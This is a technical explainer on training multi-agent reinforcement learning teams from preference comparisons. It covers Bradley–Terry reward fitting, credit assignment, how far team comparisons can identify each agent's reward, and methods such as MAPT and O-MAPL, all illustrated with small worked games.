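# Training several agents from preference comparisons: credit assignment and equilibrium selection

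## What does it mean to train several agents from comparisons?

Preference-based multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several software agents to act together without anyone having to define good behavior numerically. The agents might be warehouse robots, players in a simulated football match or machines on a production line. An evaluator compares two recordings of the whole group at work and picks the better one. After many such comparisons, a program fits a reward function to the evaluator's choices, and the agents train on it as they would on a hand-written one.

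Each recording is a joint trajectory, which consists of the environment's states and all the agents' actions at each step of an episode or part of one. The evaluator can be a person, a language model or a scripted rule. Most published multi-agent experiments use a simulated evaluator and a small simulated task, which affects how far the results generalize.

People train agents from comparisons because good reward functions are hard to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Most people can tell a well-scrambled egg from a bad one, but it is unclear how to express the difference as a function of the robot's sensor readings. Writing rewards for a team is harder still. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes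 a group in which some robots explore the terrain while others guard key places, and warns that balancing the rewards of the two roles by hand can produce a fragile design.

### One agent, then several

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. Everything the agent learns depends on the reward, and Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, note that a poorly defined one can produce unintended behaviour or greatly slow learning.

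Several agents acting in one environment play a Markov game. At each step, all n agents act at once, forming a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The next state depends on the whole joint action, and each agent i receives its own reward rᵢ(s, a). These rewards can conflict, as when two companies' delivery robots compete for the same loading bay. In a common-reward game, all the agents share one reward, so nothing can be good for one agent and bad for another.

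Even with a shared reward, an agent on its own has no "best policy" to look for. What an action brings depends on what the others do, and the others are learning too, so from where any one agent stands the environment keeps shifting. The usual substitute is the Nash equilibrium: a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. To measure how far a set of policies is from that condition, write π for the policies of all the agents, π₋ᵢ for those of everyone except agent i, and Vᵢ(π) for agent i's expected return. Then

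Nash gap(π) = Σᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ]

Each bracket is the amount agent i could gain by switching to its best response while the other agents stay the same. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

For example, in a made-up game with a single step, two robots stand between a large box and a small one. Lifting either box takes both robots. The team earns 10 for lifting the large box, 4 for lifting the small one, and nothing if the robots go to different boxes.

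| | Robot 2: large box | Robot 2: small box |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: large box** | 10 | 0 |
| **Robot 1: small box** | 0 | 4 |

If both robots go to the large box, neither can do better by leaving, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The bottom right cell, where both go to the small box, is also an equilibrium. A robot that leaves the small box on its own takes the team from 4 to 0, so neither has a reason to move, although both would be better off at the large box. In the top right cell, robot 1 could gain 4 by switching and robot 2 could gain 10, so the Nash gap is 14. (In a third equilibrium, each robot picks the large box at random with probability 2/7, and the expected payoff is about 2.9, less than in either of the others.) A team can therefore have a Nash gap of zero and still do worse than it could, even when its members have identical interests. Equilibrium selection is the problem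 of which equilibrium the learning process ends up in.

### From comparisons to a reward

To get from "this recording is better than that one" to a number, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose there is a reward r(s, a) for each step, and let R(τ) be its sum over a trajectory τ. The model gives the probability that the evaluator prefers τ¹ to τ² as

P(τ¹ ≻ τ²) = exp R(τ¹) / (exp R(τ¹) + exp R(τ²)) = σ(R(τ¹) − R(τ²)),

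where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In other words, the log-odds of the preference equal the difference between the two total rewards. With a difference of 0 the evaluator is tossing a coin; with a difference of 1 the better trajectory wins about 73% of the time, and with a difference of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

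*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from an evaluator who perceives each option's reward with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. Real people fit this model only roughly. Under the model, mistakes almost disappear when one option is much better, but a tired person sometimes clicks the wrong button however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore included a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random.

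Training then runs in two phases. In the first, a program looks for the reward function under which the recorded labels are most probable, which is the statistician's method of maximum likelihood. In practice the reward function is a neural network, and the program adjusts its weights to make this loss small:

loss(r) = − Σ log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)), summed over all the labelled pairs.

The first phase produces a learned reward, though usually more than one reward function explains the same labels equally well. In the second phase, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policies on the learned reward, and the labels are no longer used. With several agents, the only formal changes are that r takes the joint action as its input and that the second phase needs a multi-agent algorithm. *O-MAPL*, which learns from a fixed set of recordings, merges the two phases on the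 grounds that separating them makes training unstable, but it also describes the two-phase approach as typical.

Christiano and colleagues brought the procedure to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, in 2017. Others had tried learning from comparisons before, on smaller problems. The 2017 experiments each trained a single agent, either a simulated robot or a player of Atari video games. Hired contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds over each choice. Each experiment used between half an hour and five hours of human time, and the labels covered less than 1% of what the agent did. The researchers fitted the reward model while the policy trained, so the contractors kept comparing new behaviour, which stopped the policy from exploiting flaws in the learned reward. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings lacks this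 protection. For reference, the researchers also ran a synthetic evaluator, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Much of the later multi-agent work relies on such evaluators.

Methods such as the one proposed in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) also combine preference comparisons with game theory, but they train a single language model. They treat the comparison itself as a two-player game in which each side produces a response and tries to have it preferred, and they seek a Nash equilibrium of that game. In the problem discussed here, several agents act together in a shared environment, and the comparisons only supply their rewards.

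### Training together, acting apart

In principle, a whole team can be treated as a single agent, but the number of joint actions grows quickly, and five agents with ten actions each already have 100,000 at every step. The single agent would also need every member's observations, and a robot in the field often cannot see what its teammates see. If each agent instead learns by itself from the team's reward, it has to interpret rewards that its teammates may have caused out of its sight.

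Most cooperative methods take a middle way called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm can use any available information, such as the full state of the simulator and the actions and policies of all the agents. After training, each agent must act on its own observations alone. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to older work on team planning, which computed a solution for the group and then gave each member a part, and remarks that to his knowledge nobody has formally defined it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats it as a design principle that covers many algorithms. Some of these algorithms train the separate policies with the help of a central "critic", a network that estimates how well the team is doing, and stop using it once training ends.

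Value decomposition is another version, and a good deal of work on dividing credit builds on it. Let Q(s, a) be the return the team can expect if it takes the joint action a in state s and carries on from there. In its simplest form, value decomposition assumes that this one function is a sum with one term per agent:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a₁) + Q₂(s, a₂) + … + Qₙ(s, aₙ)

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced a neural-network version in which each term depends on what its agent has observed so far instead of the full state s. Agents have no individual rewards, so the algorithm compares the sum with the team's actual reward and passes the error back through the sum into every agent's network. Because each term contains only one agent's action, the agents maximize the sum by each picking the action that maximizes its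 own term. For the five agents above, that means comparing 50 numbers instead of 100,000.

The drawback is that many games cannot be written as sums. In any two-by-two table built by adding a number for the row to a number for the column, the two diagonals have the same total. In the game with the boxes, the diagonals total 14 and 0, so no Q₁ and Q₂ can reproduce it. The closest sum, if all four cells count equally, has the values 6.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 0.5, which is wrong by 3.5 in every cell. Even so, both robots would go to the large box. Amato makes the general point that agents may still find the best actions when the approximation is poor, although the plain sum often does worse than more elaborate ways of combining the terms.

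He cautions that Qᵢ does not estimate the return agent i can expect or measure what it has earned. Qᵢ is whatever value makes the sum correct. Adding 5 to one agent's term and subtracting 5 from another's changes neither the total nor any agent's choice of action.

### Credit across time and credit across agents

Credit assignment is the problem of determining which actions and which agents earned a reward. Both single agents and teams face credit assignment across time. A chess player who wins on move 40 may owe the win to a quiet move on turn 15, but the reward comes only at the end, so the learning algorithm has to work out which earlier actions deserve credit. Credit assignment across agents arises only in a group, where the algorithm has to determine which agents were responsible for the team's reward.

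Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR2*, write both sides into one formula. Their setting is a cooperative game with a single reward R at the end of the episode, and they give agent i at step t the share

rᵢ,ₜ = (agent i's weight at step t) × (weight of step t) × R,

where the weights of all the steps add up to one and so do the weights of all the agents within a step. Four agents over 50 steps make 200 shares out of one number. Getting one set of weights right does not settle the other. An analyst may know for certain that a match turned on a counterattack in the 70th minute and still have no idea which of the three players involved made the difference.

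Comparisons make both sides harder, because a label carries less information than a reward. Two 50-step clips with four agents in each contain 400 individual actions, but the evaluator's choice between them provides only one bit. *Decoding Global Preferences* (2024), an early attempt to extend preference learning to teams, begins with the criticism that existing methods failed to capture the temporal and cooperative aspects of behaviour together.

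### What an evaluator can judge

How much we can learn about individual agents from a label depends on the question the evaluator was asked. Suppose an evaluator has two clips, A and B, of a football team.

The simplest question to ask an evaluator is which of two clips shows the better team. The answer is a team comparison, a single label for the pair, which can be used directly in the Bradley–Terry formula with R as the team's total reward. The evaluator makes only one judgment per pair, but that judgment can be difficult. Mu and colleagues give the example of online battle games, where the evaluator has to weigh attackers, defenders and supporters all at once. They argue that this load leads to errors, especially as teams get larger and have more roles.

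The evaluator could instead consider one player at a time and say in which clip the goalkeeper did better, then the striker, and so on. These agent-specific comparisons give one label per agent for each pair of clips, and each agent gets its own learned reward. The labels may disagree with one another or with the team comparison, since a striker can play better in the clip where the team does worse.

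But "better for this agent" can mean two things. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers games in which the agents may have different interests, so a label records which trajectory is better for agent i. The task is to find a Nash equilibrium from a fixed set of labelled recordings, which is possible only if the recordings also cover what happens when a single agent departs from the equilibrium. Mu and colleagues study agents with a shared goal. Each agent has its own evaluator, called a teacher, that judges how well the agent fills its role, works with the others and contributes to the common result. A teacher can be a person, a script or a rule of thumb.

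In a between-agent comparison, the evaluator watches a single clip and says which of two players contributed more to what the team did. The Bradley–Terry formula can model this label by using the two players' totals in place of the totals of two trajectories. In *DPM*, Kang, Lee and Yun add comparisons of this kind to the usual comparisons of trajectories. Comparing agents is the most direct way to ask about credit, but it assumes that their contributions are comparable. That is probably true of two strikers, but Mu and colleagues would say that comparing a striker with a goalkeeper who had nothing to do gives a meaningless or misleading answer.

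## Can a comparison of whole teams show what each agent contributed?

A comparison of whole teams generally cannot show what each agent contributed, because it depends only on the sum of the agents' rewards. Suppose each agent i has its own reward rᵢ(s, a), and the team's reward at each step is r₁ + … + rₙ. A trajectory's total is then the sum of these rewards over all agents and steps, and under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of a label depends only on the two trajectories' totals.

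Now take any functions g₁(s, a), …, gₙ(s, a) that add up to zero in every state and for every joint action, and give agent i the reward rᵢ + gᵢ instead of rᵢ. The team's reward becomes

Σᵢ (rᵢ + gᵢ) = Σᵢ rᵢ + Σᵢ gᵢ = Σᵢ rᵢ.

Both splits give every trajectory the same total, so they produce the same predicted labels and the same loss, and minimizing the loss gives no reason to prefer either one. More team comparisons would not help, because each new label has the same probability under both splits. Statisticians call such a split non-identifiable.

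### Two agents, one of which does the work

In a made-up one-step game, each of two agents either works or rests. The team earns 3 if agent 1 works and 0 if agent 1 rests, whatever agent 2 does. If resting is assigned zero credit, the correct credits for working are w₁ = 3 for agent 1 and w₂ = 0 for agent 2.

Suppose the recordings contain only episodes in which both agents work and episodes in which both rest. With enough labels, the program learns that the evaluator prefers the working team about 95% of the time, which means that w₁ + w₂ = 3. The credits (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) all satisfy this equation. So do (10, −7). The credits disagree only about episodes that nobody recorded:

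| How often the evaluator should prefer … | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both working to both resting | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| only agent 1 working to both resting | 95% | 50% | 82% |
| only agent 2 working to both resting | 50% | 95% | 82% |
| only agent 1 working to only agent 2 working | 95% | 5% | 50% |

Adding trajectories in which only one agent works settles how to split the credit, because the evaluator's choices will then follow the first column. The evaluator will have no preference between agent 2 working alone and nobody working, so its labels for that pair will be random. Those labels are useful because they show that agent 2 contributes nothing.

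*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) presents a single-agent method that treats credit assignment as regression. The method counts how often each state-action pair occurs in each trajectory, then uses the difference between two trajectories' counts to explain the preference label. Anything the two trajectories have in common cancels out. In the game above, the working team always has one more "agent 1 works" and one more "agent 2 works" than the resting team. Because the two counts never vary separately, no regression can distinguish their effects.

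A training program will still produce an answer, but the answer can depend on the starting values. If w₁ and w₂ are plain numbers and the program adjusts them by gradient descent, it changes both by the same amount at every step, because the loss depends only on their sum. It ends at (1.5, 1.5) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (2.5, 0.5) if it starts from (1, −1). The equal split gives half the credit to an agent that made no difference. Data like these are easy to collect by accident, for instance by recording one well-trained team and one beginner team, so that the agents in each team are all good or all bad.

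### When team comparisons do settle individual credit

Team comparisons that cover every combination of actions can still leave the individual rewards wrong. Suppose agent 1's learned reward is 3 for working and 4 for resting, while agent 2's is −4 whenever agent 1 rests and 0 otherwise. The team totals, 3 when agent 1 works and 0 when it rests, are correct for all four combinations of actions, so no team comparison could expose the error. But if agent 1 trains on its own reward, it will learn to rest.

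This split works only because agent 2's reward depends on what agent 1 does. Team comparisons determine every agent's reward up to a constant if each agent's reward depends only on its own action, the true team return is the sum of these rewards, and the data contain enough comparisons to establish how often the evaluator prefers each combination of actions to every other.

The proof takes two joint actions, a and b, that differ only in what agent i does: x in the first and y in the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring a to b are

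R(a) − R(b) = rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y),

because the other agents' rewards are the same on both sides and cancel. The labels reveal the left-hand side, so they fix the difference between any two actions of agent i. If another set of individual rewards r̃ᵢ fits the labels too, it must have the same differences. Hence r̃ᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x) has the same value for every action x, and r̃ᵢ = rᵢ + cᵢ for some constant cᵢ. The constant raises or lowers all of agent i's actions equally and has no effect on which one is best. The labels thus reveal how much better one action is than another, but they do not reveal an absolute amount that the agent earned.

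The proof needs far fewer comparisons than the third condition allows. For five agents with ten actions each, only 45 differences are unknown, nine per agent. Comparisons in which only one agent changes its behavior would supply all of them.

The same argument holds for episodes of a fixed length if rewards depend only on actions. If rewards also depend on the state, the constant can differ between states, which may do harm. Suppose a learned reward adds 5 to agent 1's reward for every step the team spends in the left-hand room and subtracts 5 from agent 2's. The team's totals do not change, and each agent's reward still does not depend on the other's action. But agent 1 now gets more reward by steering the team into the left-hand room, whether or not that helps the team.

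### When neither agent can succeed alone

The second condition, that the true return is a sum, often fails in tasks that call for a team. If we change the game so that the team earns 1 when both agents work and 0 otherwise, no sum fits the returns, as in the game with the boxes. A program that assumes a sum can only find the closest one.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derive a formula for the sum with the smallest squared error. It holds for data in which the agents choose their actions independently and every combination occurs. In a one-step game with n agents, agent i's term for action aᵢ is

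Qᵢ(aᵢ) = (average return when agent i takes aᵢ) − (n − 1)/n × (average return overall) + kᵢ,

where the kᵢ are any numbers that add up to zero, the same freedom to shift credit between agents as before. Wang and colleagues read the formula as a comparison of what happens when the agent takes this action with what happens on average. The factor (n − 1)/n ensures that the agents' terms together account for the whole return.

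If the four cases are equally common, an agent that works sees an average return of 0.5, an agent that rests sees 0, and the overall average is 0.25. With kᵢ = 0, each agent's term is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 for working and 0 − 0.125 = −0.125 for rest. The totals are:

| | True return | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 1 | 0.75 |
| Only agent 1 works | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only agent 2 works | 0 | 0.25 |
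| Both rest | 0 | −0.25 |

Each agent thus gets 0.5 more credit for working than for resting, whatever its partner does. Working is actually worth 1 when the partner works and 0 when the partner rests, and 0.5 is the average over the partner's behavior in the data. In such a task, an agent's credit therefore depends partly on how its partner behaved in the recorded episodes. If the partner had worked in 90% of them, the credit would have been 0.9, and with 10% it would have been 0.1.

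In this game the additive fit at least favors the right action for both agents, but a small change can make it favor the wrong one. Suppose a lone worker causes damage, so that the team earns −1 if exactly one agent works, and each agent worked in only 20% of the recorded episodes. Working then earned the team 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, and resting earned it 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. The additive fit gives resting the higher credit, so two agents that follow it both rest and earn 0 instead of 1.

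Fitting the sum to preference labels instead of returns changes little. In the original version of the game, if all six pairs of cases are equally common, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when each agent gets about 0.48 for working. The fitted model then predicts that the evaluator will prefer a lone worker to an idle team 62% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. It also predicts 62% for the working team against a lone worker, where the true figure is 73%. Checking these predictions against enough labels will show that the sum is wrong, provided that the data include lone workers.

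One remedy is to write the team's reward as a sum over subsets of agents instead of a plain sum, as *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. Each subset has a separate term for what it can earn only if all its members cooperate. In the game where both must work, the two individual terms are zero and the pair's term is 1. This describes the game exactly, but the returns do not determine how to divide the pair's 1 between the two agents. Removing either agent lowers the team's reward by the full 1, so the two losses add up to twice what the team earned. An equal split seems natural, but it is a convention that no evaluator could confirm by comparing teams.

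The errors of an additive fit can accumulate over many steps, because the algorithm uses its estimates for later states to compute those for earlier ones. Wang and colleagues construct a game with two agents, two states and two actions, where the agents earn a positive reward only if they act together in one of the states. On data from random play, the fitted values grow without limit if the discount factor (the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one) is above 0.8. If the agents instead keep collecting data with policies close to their current ones, a stable solution with the optimal policy exists. In the team's tests on nine maps of the video game StarCraft II, the additive network of Sunehag and colleagues learned poorly from fixed recordings, and two methods that combine the agents' values more flexibly did much better. These experiments used the game's own reward,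 so errors in preference labels did not contribute to the additive network's poor results.

### What the labels settle for the team

If all the agents train on the team's total reward, nobody has to split it, and team comparisons can in principle provide everything that training needs. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for cooperative teams. Let R\*(τ) be the true return of a trajectory. They consider all the reward functions whose returns R(τ) satisfy

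R(τ) = R\*(τ) + c for every trajectory τ,

with one constant c for all of them. Let P(τ) be the probability that a joint policy π produces the trajectory τ. Under the learned reward, the expected return of π is

J(π) = Σ P(τ) R(τ) = Σ P(τ) (R\*(τ) + c) = J\*(π) + c,

since the probabilities add up to one. Every joint policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best joint policies under the learned reward are also the best under the true one. By the same reasoning, agents that all receive the learned team reward have the same Nash equilibria as before, including the bad ones.

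A second theorem in the paper shows that if the evaluator follows the Bradley–Terry model and the data contain every possible pair of trajectories, the learned reward approaches a member of this class as the number of labels per pair grows. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) presents the corresponding result for a single agent, that the full set of choice probabilities determines all returns up to a constant, and therefore the optimal policy.

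Neither theorem is about individual credit, because the class is defined by team returns alone. The class contains both the correct split of the work-and-rest game and the split that rewards agent 1 for resting, each with c = 0. Bui and colleagues call the learned reward "behaviorally indistinguishable" from the true one. This is true for agents that pursue the team's total, but not necessarily for agents that each pursue their own share, and the training algorithm Bui and colleagues use gives each agent a local reward.

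The conditions are also hard to meet. Five agents with ten actions each can produce 10²⁵⁰ different sequences of joint actions in 50 steps, so no dataset will ever contain every pair of sequences. Episodes that vary in length cause another difficulty, which *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out for single agents. Adding 1 to the reward at every step does not affect a comparison between two clips of equal length. But if an episode ends when the task is done, the extra reward gives agents a reason to delay finishing. The altered reward fits all the labels but lies outside the class, because it adds more to longer episodes than to shorter ones.

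The theorem also needs an evaluator who makes mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the error rate shows how far apart two returns are, while an evaluator who never errs reveals only their order. When outcomes depend on chance, their order may not show which plan is better on average. Suppose a safe plan always returns 2 and a risky one returns 3 or 0 with equal chances. The safe plan is better on average, 2 against 1.5. If the safe plan returned 1 instead, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the risky plan would be better. One version of the experiments by Bui and colleagues uses an error-free evaluator, a rule that always prefers the trajectory with the higher score. In their StarCraft tasks, order is enough because a team can only score +1 for a win or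 −1 for a loss. Their simulated-robot tasks have graded scores, so the theorem does not cover the labels the rule produces there.

### Moving reward between time steps

A trajectory's total also conceals when the team earned its reward. Skalse and colleagues determine how much freedom this leaves for a single agent with unlimited labels, and their result applies to a team's reward if the whole team counts as one agent. Comparisons of complete trajectories fix the reward except for transitions that never occur and for changes of the form

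r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns a number to each state, with the same value for all starting states. This is potential-based shaping. With γ = 1, a football team might receive 2 points whenever the ball enters the penalty area and lose 2 points whenever it leaves. The bonus arrives early and goes back later, so the total for the match is unchanged. Comparing fragments of every length, down to single steps, would remove this freedom.

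Shaping moves rewards around without changing which policies are optimal. With several agents, it also leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged if each agent's extra reward comes from a potential function. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which sets out the TAR2 scheme, takes this result from older work. Transfers between agents have no such guarantee, as in the example of the agent that earned 4 for resting.

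With a limited number of labels, a reward model has more freedom than the theorem allows, and some of that freedom is harmful. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that the loss is the same whether the model spreads the reward along the trajectory or puts all of it on the last step. In practice, the fitted rewards are sparse and spiky, and the policies have trouble learning from them. The paper adds a penalty on sudden changes in reward between neighboring steps. This improved performance, but the smoothness comes from the researchers' assumption, not from the evaluator's judgments.

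*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of training single agents from comparisons of whole segments, using ten simulated robot-arm tasks. Both fitted a score for each step to the comparisons. One then weighted each action by its own score, and the other weighted every action in a segment by the segment's total. With 500 comparisons, the policies trained on segment totals succeeded 78% of the time, against 67% or 63% for those trained on single-step scores, depending on the type of network. The segment-trained policies also agreed better with an expert policy's ranking of the segments, although the rank correlation was low in both cases (0.22 against 0.05). Part of the advantage may come from the data. Taranovic and colleagues recorded four policies of different skill, so the actions within a segment tended to be all good or all bad. They expect single-step scores to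 do better where good and bad actions alternate at random.

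## How do current methods divide a team's preference among its agents?

Team comparisons don't determine how to divide a preference among the agents, so a method that uses them to train separate policies needs another basis for the division. Four methods from 2024 and 2025 divide it through the design of a neural network, the choice of recordings, or extra labels.

Most experiments use two families of simulated tasks. In SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's computer player, and the units win or lose together. A newer version, SMACv2, varies the units and their starting positions between episodes. In MAMuJoCo, each agent controls some of the joints of one simulated robot. *O-MAPL* notes that no human-labeled preference data exist for multi-agent tasks, so scripts and language models supplied the labels.

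### Attention weights

*Decoding Global Preferences* presents MAPT, a reward model made of Transformers connected in series. A Transformer is a neural network that processes many items together. For each item, it computes attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to one, and uses them to mix in information from the other items. In MAPT, the items are moments in time and agents, so the reward for one agent's action can depend on earlier events and its teammates' actions.

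Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, describe MAPT as a weighted sum of rewards over agents and time. In simplified form, the return of a joint trajectory is

R(τ) = Σₜ wₜ Σᵢ uᵢ ρᵢ,ₜ,

where ρᵢ,ₜ is a score for agent i's action at step t, wₜ is the weight of the step and uᵢ is the weight of the agent. The program fits the scores and the weights together, by putting R(τ) into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimizing the usual loss on team comparisons. An existing multi-agent algorithm then trains the policies on the learned reward, as in any two-phase method. Kapoor and colleagues use the same two kinds of weights to divide a reward that the environment provides.

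The weight uᵢ does not reliably measure agent i's share of the credit, because different weights can fit the same team preferences. In the game where only agent 1's work matters, a working team should have a total of 3. If the model gives both agents a score of 3, any two weights that add up to one produce that total. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, agent 1 appears to have done the work, but 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.1 and 0.9 fit the labels equally well. Multiplying the weights by the scores does not help, because the products also change, from 2.7 and 0.3 in the first case to 1.5 and 1.5 in the second. The attention layers also mix information between agents, so the score in agent 1's position can partly reflect what agent 2 did. Team comparisons determine individual rewards only if each agent's reward depends on its own action alone, and MAPT drops that restriction to model cooperation.

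Attention weights therefore show which parts of a recording the model used to predict the team label. They may also match the agents' real contributions, but this has to be checked separately. Kou and colleagues did so on two difficult SMAC maps, using teams that mixed medium and poor players. When the reward model was a simple network, many poor players received more than an equal share of the weight. Of the four designs, MAPT best separated the two groups. However, all four had also trained on labels comparing each agent's performance in two recordings, so we can't infer from this check what MAPT's weights mean after training on team comparisons alone.

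The evidence about performance is also mixed. *Decoding Global Preferences* reports substantial improvements on cooperative tasks and a learned reward that closely resembles one written by experts. Kou and colleagues dispute the resemblance on one SMAC map, MMM2. They plotted MAPT's predicted rewards against the true ones and concluded that the model had failed to reconstruct them. They also trained policies on MAPT's rewards with ICQ, an offline algorithm. Over their 24 datasets, these policies had an average return of 4.6, compared with 1.4 for policies trained with a plain network as the reward model, 5.3 for policies that imitated the recordings, and 8.9 for policies trained on the true reward. Kou and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they built the datasets to be hard for methods like MAPT. Their table also has identical imitation scores for two different maps, which suggests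 a copying error, so small differences in it deserve little trust.

### Learning values instead of rewards

*O-MAPL* has no separate reward model. It takes a fixed set of labeled pairs of joint trajectories and fits a value function to the labels directly. The derivation starts from a modified goal, in which the team should earn a high return without straying far from the behavior in the recordings. Let μ(a|s) be the probability that the recorded team chose joint action a in state s, and let β set the strength of the pull toward the recordings. The best achievable values then satisfy

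Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = β log Σₐ μ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β).

V is a "soft" maximum. It lies between the average and the highest of the Q-values, and it gets closer to the highest as β shrinks. Moving one term to the other side of the first equation gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)].

This is the inverse Bellman operator. Given Q, we can calculate V and then r, so every Q corresponds to exactly one reward function. Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and the next state has two joint actions, equally common in the recordings, with Q-values of 2 and 0. Then V is log(0.5e² + 0.5), or about 1.43. A joint action that leads to this state and has a Q-value of 3 has a reward of 3 − 0.9 × 1.43, or about 1.71.

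O-MAPL substitutes the right-hand side for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the labels train Q itself. Once Q is known, so is the best policy:

π(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

In the example, the new policy chooses the better of the two joint actions 88% of the time, up from 50% in the recordings. The method does not need to run reinforcement learning on a learned reward, which removes one place where errors can build up.

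The single-agent version of this idea already existed. For a team, O-MAPL splits both functions into local ones:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ) + b and V(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ(oᵢ) + b,

where oᵢ is what agent i observes, and the weights wᵢ are learned and never negative. If every weight is 1 and b is 0, this is the plain sum of Sunehag and colleagues.

### Why O-MAPL keeps the mixing linear

The log-likelihood of a single label is log σ(x), where x is the difference between the two returns that Q implies. This function is concave in x. With linear mixing, x is a weighted sum of the local values, so the log-likelihood is also concave in those values, and an algorithm that climbs it cannot get stuck on a minor peak. If the local values instead pass through a two-layer network, x is no longer linear in them, and *O-MAPL* proves that this guarantee is lost. It also cites earlier offline work in which two-layer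 mixing overfitted small datasets.

The guarantee is limited. The objective is concave in the local values when the weights are fixed, and in the weights when the local values are fixed, but it need not be concave in both together because x contains products of the two. In practice, neural networks produce the local values, and the objective is generally not concave in a network's parameters.

Concavity also doesn't pick out one split, because value can still move between the agents' terms without changing the total. O-MAPL adds a regularizer, a term that stops the implied rewards from growing without limit, but it doesn't affect how the agents share the reward because it depends only on the team's reward. For an implied team reward r at one step, the term is r − r²/2, which is largest at r = 1 and favors an even spread over time. If the rewards at two steps must add up to 4, rewards of 2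 and 2 score 0 in total, while rewards of 4 and 0 score −4.

O-MAPL also has to keep V equal to the soft maximum of Q. Summing over all joint actions would take too long for a large team, so it uses another loss, the average over the recordings of

eᶻ − z − 1, where z = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β.

The derivative with respect to V is zero when eᶻ averages 1 in each state, which is the definition of V rearranged. The program alternates between fitting the local Q-functions and weights to the labels and updating the local V-functions to reduce this second loss.

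### What "local-global consistency" guarantees

Each agent still needs a policy that uses only its own observations. O-MAPL obtains one by weighted imitation. Agent i's policy maximizes the average over the recordings of

exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β) × log πᵢ(aᵢ|oᵢ).

Each agent learns to imitate its own recorded actions, giving more weight to moments when the team's joint action was good. All agents get the same weight for the same recorded moment.

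The agents can do this separately. By the local-global consistency theorem, if each agent finds its own best policy, the policies together also solve the team's imitation problem among all joint policies in which the agents act independently. This holds because the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per agent, and maximizing each term maximizes the sum.

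The theorem does not guarantee that the agents receive the right credit. In the game where only agent 1's work matters, suppose Q is exactly right, β = 1 and the recordings contain all four combinations of work and rest equally often. Agent 1 then learns to work 95% of the time. Agent 2's two actions appear equally often in good and bad episodes, so it stays at 50%, which is correct for an agent that makes no difference. If the recordings show only teams where both work or both rest, the theorem still holds, but agent 2 also learns to work 95% of the time.

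It also does not guarantee that the team does well. Suppose two robots earn 1 if they use the same door, left or right, and 0 otherwise, and the recordings contain every combination equally often. Each robot earned as much on average with the left door as with the right, so each learns to choose at random, and they use the same door half the time. These are the best independent policies for the imitation problem, but the team earns no more on average than it did in the recordings.

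The local Q-functions do affect the policies if the weights are fixed and the recorded agents acted independently. O-MAPL shows that agent i's policy is then proportional to μᵢ(aᵢ|oᵢ) exp(wᵢqᵢ/β), with a normalizing factor that depends on the other agents' value functions. O-MAPL presents this dependence as support for credit assignment, but the factor is the same for all of agent i's actions, so it cannot change which one is most probable.

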